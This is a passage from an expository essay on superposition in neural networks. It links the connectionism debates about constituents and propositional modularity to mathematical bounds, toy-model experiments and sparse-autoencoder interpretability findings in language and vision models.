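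But a later unit needs only the layer's position along the French direction, not the summand (3, 4). That position is 5 whether the sentence is about money or the weather. Similarly, a ship sailing north-east at ten knots is moving north at about seven knots, and this northward speed determines when it will reach a given latitude, even though no part of the ship is heading due north. The French feature is present in the layer in the same sense that northward motion is present in the ship's motion.

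A classicist who insists on literal parts could accept such an aspect of the layer's state and still deny that it is a constituent. It would be harder to deny that it has effects. If the position along the French direction had no effects because the two activations produced them all, then a diamond's hardness wouldn't help it scratch glass either, because its atoms and their bonds would produce the scratch.

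A superposed feature behaves like a reusable constituent only to the extent that interference from overlapping directions is small. A written "A" has the same shape in "A and B" as on its own, but in the layer with three lamps, turning on the green lamp halved the position along the red direction.

### Functional compositionality

van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, accepted that a network's vectors needn't contain their constituents and denied that this made them unstructured. He distinguished two ways of building a complex representation. Concatenative composition preserves the constituents inside the result, as writing "P" and "Q" side by side does. Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for making the whole from its constituents and for getting them back.

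Van Gelder's example uses Gödel numbers, which logicians assign to formulas. Suppose the sign for "not" has number 3 and the letter P has number 5. One can then give "not P" the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers the 3 and the 5, but the written numeral contains neither digit. Van Gelder points out that every printed 5 has a flat top, and no part of the numeral 1944 does.

By this standard, (7, 1) is a compositional representation of French and money, because adding the two vectors produces it and the two readouts recover the strengths. It is also easier to use than a Gödel number, which has to be factorised first, because a later neuron can pick out the French feature and use it in a single step. This partly answers the complaint that the constituents have no effects until some further process extracts them.

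The layer with three lamps meets van Gelder's standard only if the lamps are never all on at once, so whether its features count as functional constituents depends on which lamps are on together. Classical symbols don't have this limitation, since a written list of three colours is as easy to read as a list of two.

Van Gelder thought that functional composition could in principle explain systematicity, but classicists were not persuaded. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand thought Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument failed, but argued that their conclusion survives Smolensky's and van Gelder's counterexamples. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still attacking Smolensky's proposal, which by then was that mental representations are vectors that encode classical tree structures.

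### Sixteen propositions in one network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a more drastic conclusion from shared storage. They argued that beliefs would not exist if certain connectionist models gave the best account of human memory, but they didn't argue that the models were correct.

As Ramsey and colleagues describe it, everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Everyday psychology also allows one belief to be active while another is inactive. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying, and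 he may have relied on either belief or on both. Ramsey and colleagues call this set of assumptions propositional modularity.

Their Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. It had to judge 16 propositions about animals. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". Half of the input units encoded the animal and half encoded the attribute. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It then answered correctly for two propositions that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

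A network of this size has 68 weights and 5 constants, enough to reserve a few for each proposition, but Ramsey and colleagues saw no such division. Many weights contributed to each answer, and each weight carried information about many propositions. The researchers concluded that no distinct state or part of the network represented any one proposition, so it made no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition had played a causal role, for example whether "Dogs have paws" had influenced the answer to "Dogs have fur".

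They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and nobody could identify which ones held the extra proposition. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks that learned the same propositions could also differ in many weights.

Ramsey and colleagues also used the two networks for a different argument, which Jerry Fodor had suggested to them. Indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and in connectionist terms they might have nothing in common that would support a scientific law. Yet everyday psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as a single kind. Fodor had used much the same observation about money to defend the higher-level sciences from reduction, but Ramsey and colleagues used it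 to suggest that the higher-level kind doesn't exist. The observation alone can't support both conclusions, and if it counted against the existence of beliefs, it would also count against the existence of money.

### Weights and activations

Some critics suggested that the beliefs were in the activations of the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" gave these units the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and every other proposition had its own four values. Ramsey and colleagues replied that an activation pattern doesn't last long enough to be a belief. People can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

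Hinton and colleagues had made a similar point about memory, writing that "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The network keeps a set of weights that can re-create the patterns, and each weight helps to store many of them. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes a model in which the memory of an event is the change it made to the weights. The changes from different events add up in the same connections.

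Superposition can occur in activations or in weights. An activation vector carries several features of the current input and lasts only until the network processes the next one. Weights store many items until the weights change, whether or not the network is using those items.

A network can superpose features in its activations without superposing readouts in its weights. In the three-lamp example, neurons A and B carried red and green at the same time, but each output weight belonged to only one readout. Network A shows the reverse. Its weights stored 16 propositions, but its hidden units never had to carry two propositions at once, because it received only one at a time.

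Fodor and McLaughlin's argument is about activations, while Ramsey and colleagues' is mainly about weights. If later units can respond to French and money separately, a network can represent more than one content at a time with a single activation pattern. But this is no evidence that the network stores its facts separately in its weights.

Another suggestion was that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce a certain activation pattern, just as solubility is a lasting disposition of a sugar cube. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but denied that they are separate enough. The same weights give the network all its dispositions, and they saw no way to say that one disposition had influenced an answer while another had not.

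### Sharing weights without sharing effects

A network with only two weights shows that shared storage and separate effects are compatible. Suppose an output unit should give 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). The weights (1.5, 1.5) would store only the first of these facts, and (0.5, −0.5) would store only the other. Adding them gives the weights (2, 1), which store both:

input (1, 1): 2 + 1 = 3

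input (1, −1): 2 − 1 = 1

Both weights contribute to both answers. But when the input is (1, 1), the component (0.5, −0.5) contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If we deleted that component, the weights would be (1.5, 1.5) and the answer would still be 3. The network would have lost only one fact, just as Henry forgot only one.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel make this kind of reply with a network of their own. They attribute to Ramsey and colleagues the idea that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too, and they present their network as a counterexample. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one could add or delete a single representation.

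The component (0.5, −0.5) has separate effects even though it is spread over both weights, which answers the objection that whatever has separate effects in such a network isn't really distributed. But the component is a separate part only if components of a set of weights can count as parts, as well as individual weights and groups of them. The premise that Network A has no separate state for each proposition also depends on whether components can count as parts.

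The example with two weights is also unusually simple because its inputs are at right angles. If they overlapped, deleting one component would change the answer to the other input. Hinton and colleagues note that patterns at right angles prevent interference between stored items but also prevent useful generalisation. If a network's patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, learning that chimpanzees like onions will raise its estimate that gorillas do too. Network A's correct answer about cats' legs probably depended on this kind of overlap, which also makes its propositions hard to separate.

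Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden way of separating the propositions would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find one. That seems fair for Network A. It is less fair as a defence of the general claim that separate causal roles make no sense in a network with shared weights, because the two-weight example refutes that claim.

### Causes without separate parts

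Egan argues that propositions could have separate causal roles in a network even if each has no separate structure. To rule this out, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that a representation needs its own structure to cause anything, and they never argue for this. Egan adds that a state can be distinct in one science even if its realisers form no distinct unit in a lower-level science. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell disease, which she says has no biochemical characterisation, but biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s. Money would be a better example, because payments have effects even though physics has no category for them.

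Andy Clark offered a test for separate causal roles that doesn't involve looking for separate structures. As Stich explains it in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have performed the action without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats didn't, even if the same weights store both.

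Stich objects that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train wasn't a cause.

This is a good objection to Clark's test, but it has little to do with networks. A mains lamp with a backup battery would stay on if the mains failed, even though the mains is lighting it now. In the network with two weights, we can avoid the difficulty by calculating what each component contributes to the present answer instead of asking what would have happened without it. This requires a definite way of dividing up the weights, which Network A may not have.

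The two disputes therefore depend on different assumptions. Fodor and McLaughlin rely mostly on the view that only literal parts can be constituents. If so, summands are not constituents, and it is uncontroversial that something absent has no effects. Ramsey and colleagues also need the view that only separate parts can have separate effects. We can reject their conclusion by denying this, even if we accept that Network A has no separate part for each proposition.

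### The dispute about present models

Some recent work revives Smolensky's side of the argument. McCoy (2025) presents the hypothesis that trained networks structure their vectors as tensor products without being designed to. To test this, one trains a tensor product representation to approximate an existing network's vectors. A close fit would show that items and roles account for those vectors, which is evidence of functional composition. That evidence wouldn't satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin, because the summands would be no more literally present than before, and showing that later layers use them would require intervening on the network.

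Raphaël Millière makes a similar case for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, he proposes that they combine distributed representations through attention, without concatenating symbols. Attention lets a Transformer draw on information from other positions in the text. He calls the result "fuzzy variable binding" and concludes that classical models are not the only route to systematic behaviour.

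Whether networks have separate beliefs now also matters in practice. Tsvetkov, in a student thesis at Brown University, discusses propositional interpretability, which aims to describe networks in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. She cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who points out that a network believing a dangerous outcome has occurred is very different from one desiring it. If Ramsey and colleagues' argument applied to present models, there might be no separate states for such a method to find. But a method that looked only for separate groups of weights or neurons could also miss beliefs stored as overlapping components.

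## Mathematical limits and experiments on small networks

Features that share neurons can have separate effects only if they don't interfere with one another too much. Researchers can most easily study how much sharing is possible, and when training leads to it, by choosing the features themselves, because they then know what a network should represent.

### Storing many features

A layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. Suppose we choose each direction by tossing a coin for every neuron, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and scaling the result to length 1. The overlap between two such directions is the number of neurons on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by 1,000. An overlap of 0.2 or more, positive or negative, requires them to agree or disagree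 on at least 600 neurons, which happens for fewer than one pair in 200 million. A set of 20,000 directions has just under 200 million pairs, so on average it contains fewer than one pair with an overlap that large, and at least one such set must contain none.

The chance of a large overlap shrinks exponentially as the number of neurons grows, so the number of directions can grow exponentially. With 2,000 neurons, the same argument gives more than 400 million directions.

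Small overlaps can add up. If ten other features are active and each overlaps with the French feature by 0.2, the interference could be twice as large as the signal, though usually much of it cancels. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical interference from *k* active features in *d* dimensions at about √(k/d), which is 0.1 for ten features and 1,000 neurons. But Shi and colleagues report a theorem that if a single fixed set of weighted sums has to work for every combination of active features, not just typical ones, the number of neurons must grow nearly as the square of *k*. A method that searches for a small set of features to account for each activation vector needs a number of neurons roughly proportional to *k*.

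A researcher can run such a search, but a neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum. A layer may therefore hold information that later units can't use, as in the three-lamp example. In that case, the layer's activations don't realise a feature that is defined by its effects on those units.

### Computing new features

A network needs only a direction for each feature to store it, but computing new features also requires weights that specify which stored features to combine. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive lower bounds from the size of that specification.

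In one problem, a network has to output a list of features in a different order. A thousand features have 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 possible orders, so weights that can produce any of them must hold at least 8,500 bits. In general, reordering *m* features requires on the order of *m* log *m* bits, as does computing *m* new features that are each the AND of two old ones (active only when both are). Allowing errors on a fixed fraction of the inputs doesn't change this rate of growth.

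A layer with *n* inputs and *n* neurons has *n*² weights. If a network has a fixed number of such layers and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, computing *m* features requires *n* to be at least of order √(*m* log *m*). So *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features, though they could store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of *m* ANDs exactly with about √*m* · log *m* neurons, provided that only a few inputs are active at once. For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000, whereas storing a million features takes about 20 neurons.

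When each input affects only a few outputs, the construction assigns each output a group of neurons and routes the relevant inputs to that group. The groups overlap, so each neuron serves many outputs. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found small networks that had learned this arrangement through ordinary training.

These bounds help with a problem from the three-lamp example, in which the layer had a position along infinitely many directions but only three of them counted as features. A layer can have many directions with almost no extra weights, but later units need weights to respond to them. If features must affect later units, the weights limit how many features a group of neurons can realise.

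The lower bound applies to a design that could compute any list of ANDs, given suitable weights. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network for one particular list, the list of all possible pairs, can be smaller. Each neuron in this network adds up a random selection of the input features and subtracts 1, so it is active only when at least two of those features are active. To detect French and money together, a readout averages all the neurons that receive both. Suppose there are 100 of these neurons, and five of them also receive a dog feature. A French sentence about money gives an average of 1. A French sentence about dogs activates only those five, giving an average of 0.05, so a later unit can easily distinguish the two.

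The number of neurons this takes grows more slowly than any power of the number of features. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the formula includes a logarithm raised to the eighth power, a factor of about 25 billion for a million features. The construction is more useful as an example of realisation than as a design. The readout gives all 100 neurons the same weight, so exchanging the activations of any two would leave it unchanged. This puts their contributions even closer to the aggregate end of Endicott's spectrum than those of the two neurons in the three-lamp example.

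Hänni and colleagues also prove that suitable weighted sums can read every AND off a wide enough layer with random weights. If a feature were anything that some possible unit could read, an untrained network would have all these features. It seems better to require that the network's actual later units respond to the feature. A successful readout is then only part of the evidence that the neurons realise the feature.

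Sharing also affects when errors occur. If the readout of French is badly wrong on some input, many ANDs that involve French may fail together. The average number of errors can therefore be high even when most inputs produce none. For the ANDs of all pairs of features, when few enough features are active, Li and colleagues find that bringing the average number of errors close to zero takes twice as many dimensions as making it almost certain that there are no errors. If the ANDs had no features in common, they wouldn't fail together in this way, and the gap would disappear.

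### What training chooses

Theorems of this kind concern what weights could do. To find out which weights training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with the same equations as the three-lamp network, plus adjustable constants. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to reproduce the features, and errors on more important features counted more. In one experiment, 20 features passed through five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

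When every feature was always present, the network represented the five most important ones in a dimension each and omitted the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five along overlapping directions, starting with pairs of less important features that pointed in opposite directions. Networks without the final ReLU never did this, because the interference always outweighed the benefit of representing extra features.

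A smaller case shows why the changes are abrupt. Suppose two features must share one dimension, and each is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. An error on the main feature adds 1 to the loss, and an error on the extra one adds *I*, which is at most 1. Omitting the extra feature gives an average loss of *I* × *p*. Sharing the dimension by giving the features opposite directions gives an average loss of (1 + *I*) × *p*², because both outputs are wrong when both features are present. Sharing is therefore better when *p* is below *I*/(1 + *I*). This threshold is one half if the features are equally important, and one eleventh if the extra one is a tenth as important. The two arrangements have equal loss at the threshold but quite different weights, so the best solution jumps from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance,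 and found similarly sharp boundaries between omitting the extra feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the extra feature the whole dimension.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), another early study, analyses the same choice mathematically in a simpler model. Shi and colleagues explain that features in this model share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, kurtosis is one divided by the probability that the feature is active, so such a feature can share dimensions only if it is active on fewer than one input in three.

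Sparsity in the training data helps to explain why a neuron contributes to several features because it shaped the weights, but it is not a realiser of those features.

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Where possible, the networks represented features that tended to occur together at right angles. Interference was more likely between features that never occurred together. Training therefore tends to prevent features from using the same neuron at the same time, and much of the sharing that remains is between features that use it at different times. But this tendency is imperfect, and independent features will sometimes be active at the same time.

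### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution. With 100 features and only 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense, but neurons mixed several features when the features were sparse.

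In one recurring pattern, a neuron receives two features, P and Q, with weights 2 and −½, and sends its activation to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If Q is −1 and P is 0, the neuron's activation is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for Q and an output only ¼ too high for P. If P is 1 and Q is 0, the activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for P but an output of 4 for Q. Another neuron corrects this by strongly inhibiting Q's output whenever P is positive. This makes the sum at Q's output negative, and the final ReLU turns it into 0.

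The inhibiting neuron need not respond to Q, so a list of the neurons that do could omit it, yet without it Q's output would be wrong whenever P was positive. Whether it counts as a realiser depends on the property in question. It does nothing to produce Q's output of 1 when Q is −1, but it helps to produce the correct output of 0 when only P is present. The two neurons also perform different functions, so this case is closer to the mechanism end of Endicott's spectrum than the storage of features is.

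### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

A low error can be poor evidence that a network is computing more functions than it has neurons. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that it was computing all 100 functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design, which mixed a little of the other features into each target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

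Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, also left out the mixing, but penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. An error of 1 then adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of ½, rather than four. Ignoring half the features therefore produces a very large loss, and the network learned to compute all 100 functions about equally well.

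Each feature strongly activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. To test whether these groups of neurons identified the features, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on a second feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output was for the second feature. This differs from the French and money example, in which both features used the same two neurons in different proportions. Here, a feature can be described fairly accurately as the activity of a particular group of neurons, even though the groups overlap.

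The particular groups hardly mattered, however. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks with groups of their own design, using only three adjustable numbers for all the weights. The best had an error measure about 1.12 times that of the trained network, compared with 1.13 times for a network of the same simplified form that used the trained network's own groups. On Aizawa and Gillett's test, these networks seem to realise the same functions in different ways. Polger and Shapiro could reply that the networks all work in the same way and differ only in their groups.

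### Sharing by chance

A neuron can also come to represent several features even when the network has more neurons than it needs. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows how random initial weights can cause this. By chance, the same neuron may start with the strongest connection to both the dog feature and the aeroplane feature. If training favours sparse activations, it strengthens each feature's strongest connection and weakens the rest, so that neuron may end up representing both.

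With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, we would expect about eight pairs of features to start on the same neuron. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and training tends to separate them. If they push in opposite directions, a ReLU can remove the interference as long as they don't occur together, so training doesn't need to separate them. About half of the eight pairs should therefore still share a neuron after training.

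No change of axes would remove this kind of sharing, because the training favours the neurons' own axes. But a different random start could remove it without making the network any worse. In related experiments, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that starting neurons with negative constants made more of them respond to a single feature without reducing accuracy, even when there were fewer neurons than features. So two features may share a neuron even if they have nothing in common and another arrangement would have worked just as well.

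### Pushing towards one neuron per feature

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce the sharing of neurons among features in real but small language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained Transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily combine many features or help to spread one feature over many units.

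They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. At the same overall accuracy in predicting text, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary dense ones. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then copied the second neuron's information to the end of the string. The circuit had 12 units and 9 connections.

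*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result from neurons to single weights. It finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. This would make it easier to say which weights belong to which function, which Ramsey and colleagues could not do for their network of 16 propositions.

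Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Even in sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that several units often represented a concept together while also serving other functions, especially in harder tasks. They suggest that a little sharing may be useful in itself, or that much wider models would eliminate it. The experiment shows that a language model can do without much of the usual sharing if it has enough units and computation, but not that the features of a dense model are single neurons.

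### The simulated larger network

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition is "noisily simulating" a larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. On this reading, the French feature is a neuron of the larger network, and the activations of the real neurons realise its activity. This resembles Putnam's comparison between an abstract computing machine and the physical device that runs it. The real network can realise the pattern of causes and effects that the larger network would have. But the larger network doesn't exist as an object with its own parts, just as a simulated calculator has no physical buttons.

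This claim goes beyond the observation that features share neurons. It implies that the features interact as the larger network's neurons would, through relatively few connections, and that any other interaction is error. Hänni and colleagues give a precise version for circuits of ANDs and similar operations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width *d* can emulate a circuit of width d^1.5 if few of the circuit's units are active at a time. A network 10,000 neurons wide could thus emulate a circuit a million units wide. An extra layer after each step reduces the interference so that errors don't build up.

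Gao and colleagues tested something like this claim by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translated between their activations. They changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. This is some evidence that parts of the dense model work like parts of a sparser one. But the researchers had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, and a different sparse model might have matched it just as well.

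Interference limits the match. A realiser should be sufficient for what it realises, given the background conditions, but the three-lamp network was in the same state whether the lamps were all on or all off. A larger network with a neuron for each lamp would be in a different state in each case. The smaller network therefore can't realise all the states of the larger one. At best, it realises those in which few features are active.

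Some errors are also systematic. Shi and colleagues report that, in the network that computed 100 functions, the outputs were on average about 0.81 times their correct size. Reducing every output limits the interference that active features cause in the outputs of inactive ones. "Noisily" is therefore slightly misleading, because the reduction is part of how the network solves its task. Strictly, its neurons realise the power to produce the smaller outputs.

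Interference also allows small changes in many features to add up to a large change in the readout of another. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the French feature by 0.05. Raising each of them by only 0.1 would raise the French readout by 0.5, but in the larger network it would not affect the French neuron. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small input changes that did the most damage, and found that their networks' vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition developed.

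It seems best to treat the larger network as an idealisation, like a pendulum without friction. It can predict much of what the real network does, and we can learn from the cases where it fails. But we also have to describe the interference to say exactly which properties the neurons realise.

### From small networks to large ones

Elhage and colleagues think that superposition, and the mix of neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several, probably occur in large models too. They are much less confident about the geometric patterns, and say it is "very unclear" what else will generalise. In their absolute-value networks, many neurons responded strongly to one main feature and weakly to others. Researchers had already seen similar behaviour in language models, which is encouraging, but it could have other causes.

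The most important difference from language models is that the small networks received a ready-made list of features, usually independent of one another and equally sparse. Their designers also chose how heavily to penalise each error, and changing only this penalty determined whether 50 neurons computed 50 functions or 100. A language model learns to predict text, and nobody gives it a list of features. If one of its neurons responds to both poetry and dice, researchers have to work out whether two features share the neuron or they have misidentified what it represents.

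## What is observed in trained language and vision models

### What neurons respond to

To find out what a neuron in a trained model does, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions this neuron alongside one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. These examples show that polysemantic neurons exist, but not how common they are.

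In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2, based on text that activated it. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored each description by how closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual activations. According to The Decoder, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

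The other neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, so it may have failed to recognise the single thing that a neuron responds to. High scores can mislead too. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether GPT-2's neurons were active on all the text that fitted their descriptions and on no other text. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

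Words with several meanings can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. A neuron that responds to river banks and savings banks may just detect the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) applies standard measures of polysemanticity to text containing ambiguous words. About 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word and did not involve genuinely different concepts. The proportion is presumably lower in ordinary text, where fewer words are ambiguous. A shared word also can't explain a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean.

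### A few neurons for one task

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B contributes to subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They found that about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons accounted for nearly all of the effect. If most features were spread thinly over many neurons, we would expect even a simple task like this to involve far more of them.

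Earlier work made neurons look less useful partly because it measured a layer's output, whose coordinates are weighted sums of the neurons' activations and do not form a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. This is good evidence that neurons are natural parts of such a layer.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that even smaller groups, of at most 16 neurons, could explain what at least one layer contributed to the model's prediction on about 6.7 per cent of prompts. On 2.5 per cent of prompts, they could explain the contributions of eight or more layers.

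These findings concern only one half of the many-to-many relation. They show that some behaviour depends on few neurons, but not that those neurons do nothing else. The neurons that make verbs agree could also respond to dice or poetry, which the test sentences never mentioned.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many researchers responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for better units. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Its first step computes a strength fᵢ for each direction on the list, and its second step uses the strengths to reconstruct the activation vector *x*:

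fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

reconstruction = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the constants *b* and cᵢ, and the directions dᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the aim is to minimise the average of:

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many directions at once. The number λ sets the strength of the second penalty. Without the second term, a list with more directions than neurons would usually allow infinitely many exact reconstructions of the same vector.

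In the two-neuron layer, the autoencoder could rewrite (7, 1) exactly as 5 times the French direction plus 5 times the money direction, with a loss of 10λ. But the penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate strengths. If λ is 1 and only the French feature is active, at strength 5, an exact reconstruction has a loss of 5, while a strength of 4.5 gives a lower loss of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. Some newer versions avoid this by limiting how many directions can be active, often to between 32 and 150, instead of penalising their strengths.

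Researchers usually call the items on the list features. "Learned features" is a safer term, because we need further evidence to show that an item represents anything or affects the original network.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model and obtained more than 4,000 features from its layer of 512 neurons. They chose the length of each list of features, from 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied the list with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons. Their result shows that a list much longer than the number of neurons can consist largely of items that people can interpret, but it isn't a count of the layer's features.

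In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using lists of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that about 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the entries, respectively, were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million in use, so the number in use did not appear to be approaching a natural total. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

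### Learned features compared with neurons

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also compares 100 randomly chosen neurons with 100 randomly chosen learned features, using a language model to test how well short descriptions fit them. The learned features were easier to describe on average, which is the usual result in such tests. But learned features aren't always monosemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* finds that 18 to 32 per cent of the active learned features in each layer of GPT-2 failed to distinguish different senses of the same word. One responded in much the same way to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". The proportion of such features was almost the same in a set of learned features four times as large.

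In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features learned by transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The neurons could be strongly positive or strongly negative, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features when only the strongest activations were considered, but noticeably harder over a wider range. For instance, a neuron might respond strongly only to dice but weakly to both dice and poetry.

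Many learned features also have weights that closely match those of a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in 13 transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The features generally accounted for about half or more of the activity in later layers, but far less in early ones. In one layer they examined closely, a typical matching feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron.

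Other learned features did seem to separate things that neurons mix. When the language model Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no neuron specific to red. Some learned features combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For about three quarters of them, the best learned feature was most active on text that contained the phrase, but the best neuron was for almost none of them. They aren't sure that the original model uses such features.

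How interpretable a unit seems can also depend on how researchers display it. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used two older methods and a new one to make pictures that activated 100 learned features of the vision model DINOv3. People rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average ratings were 1.92 and 1.95 for the older methods and 2.92 for the new one. The features were the same for all three methods, so a low rating may reflect a poor choice of pictures.

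### Different lists for the same activations

The list of features found in a layer depends on several choices, including how long the list is. If there were one correct list, we would hope that different training runs would find at least parts of it. A single learned feature for "bank" on a short list may become separate features for investment banks and river banks on a longer one, which researchers call feature splitting. In 2025, Leask and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders don't find canonical units, meaning units that are complete and can't be divided further. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, and many of those directions broke down into others. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

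Another difficulty is feature absorption, in which a general learned feature does not activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because there is a separate feature for that word.

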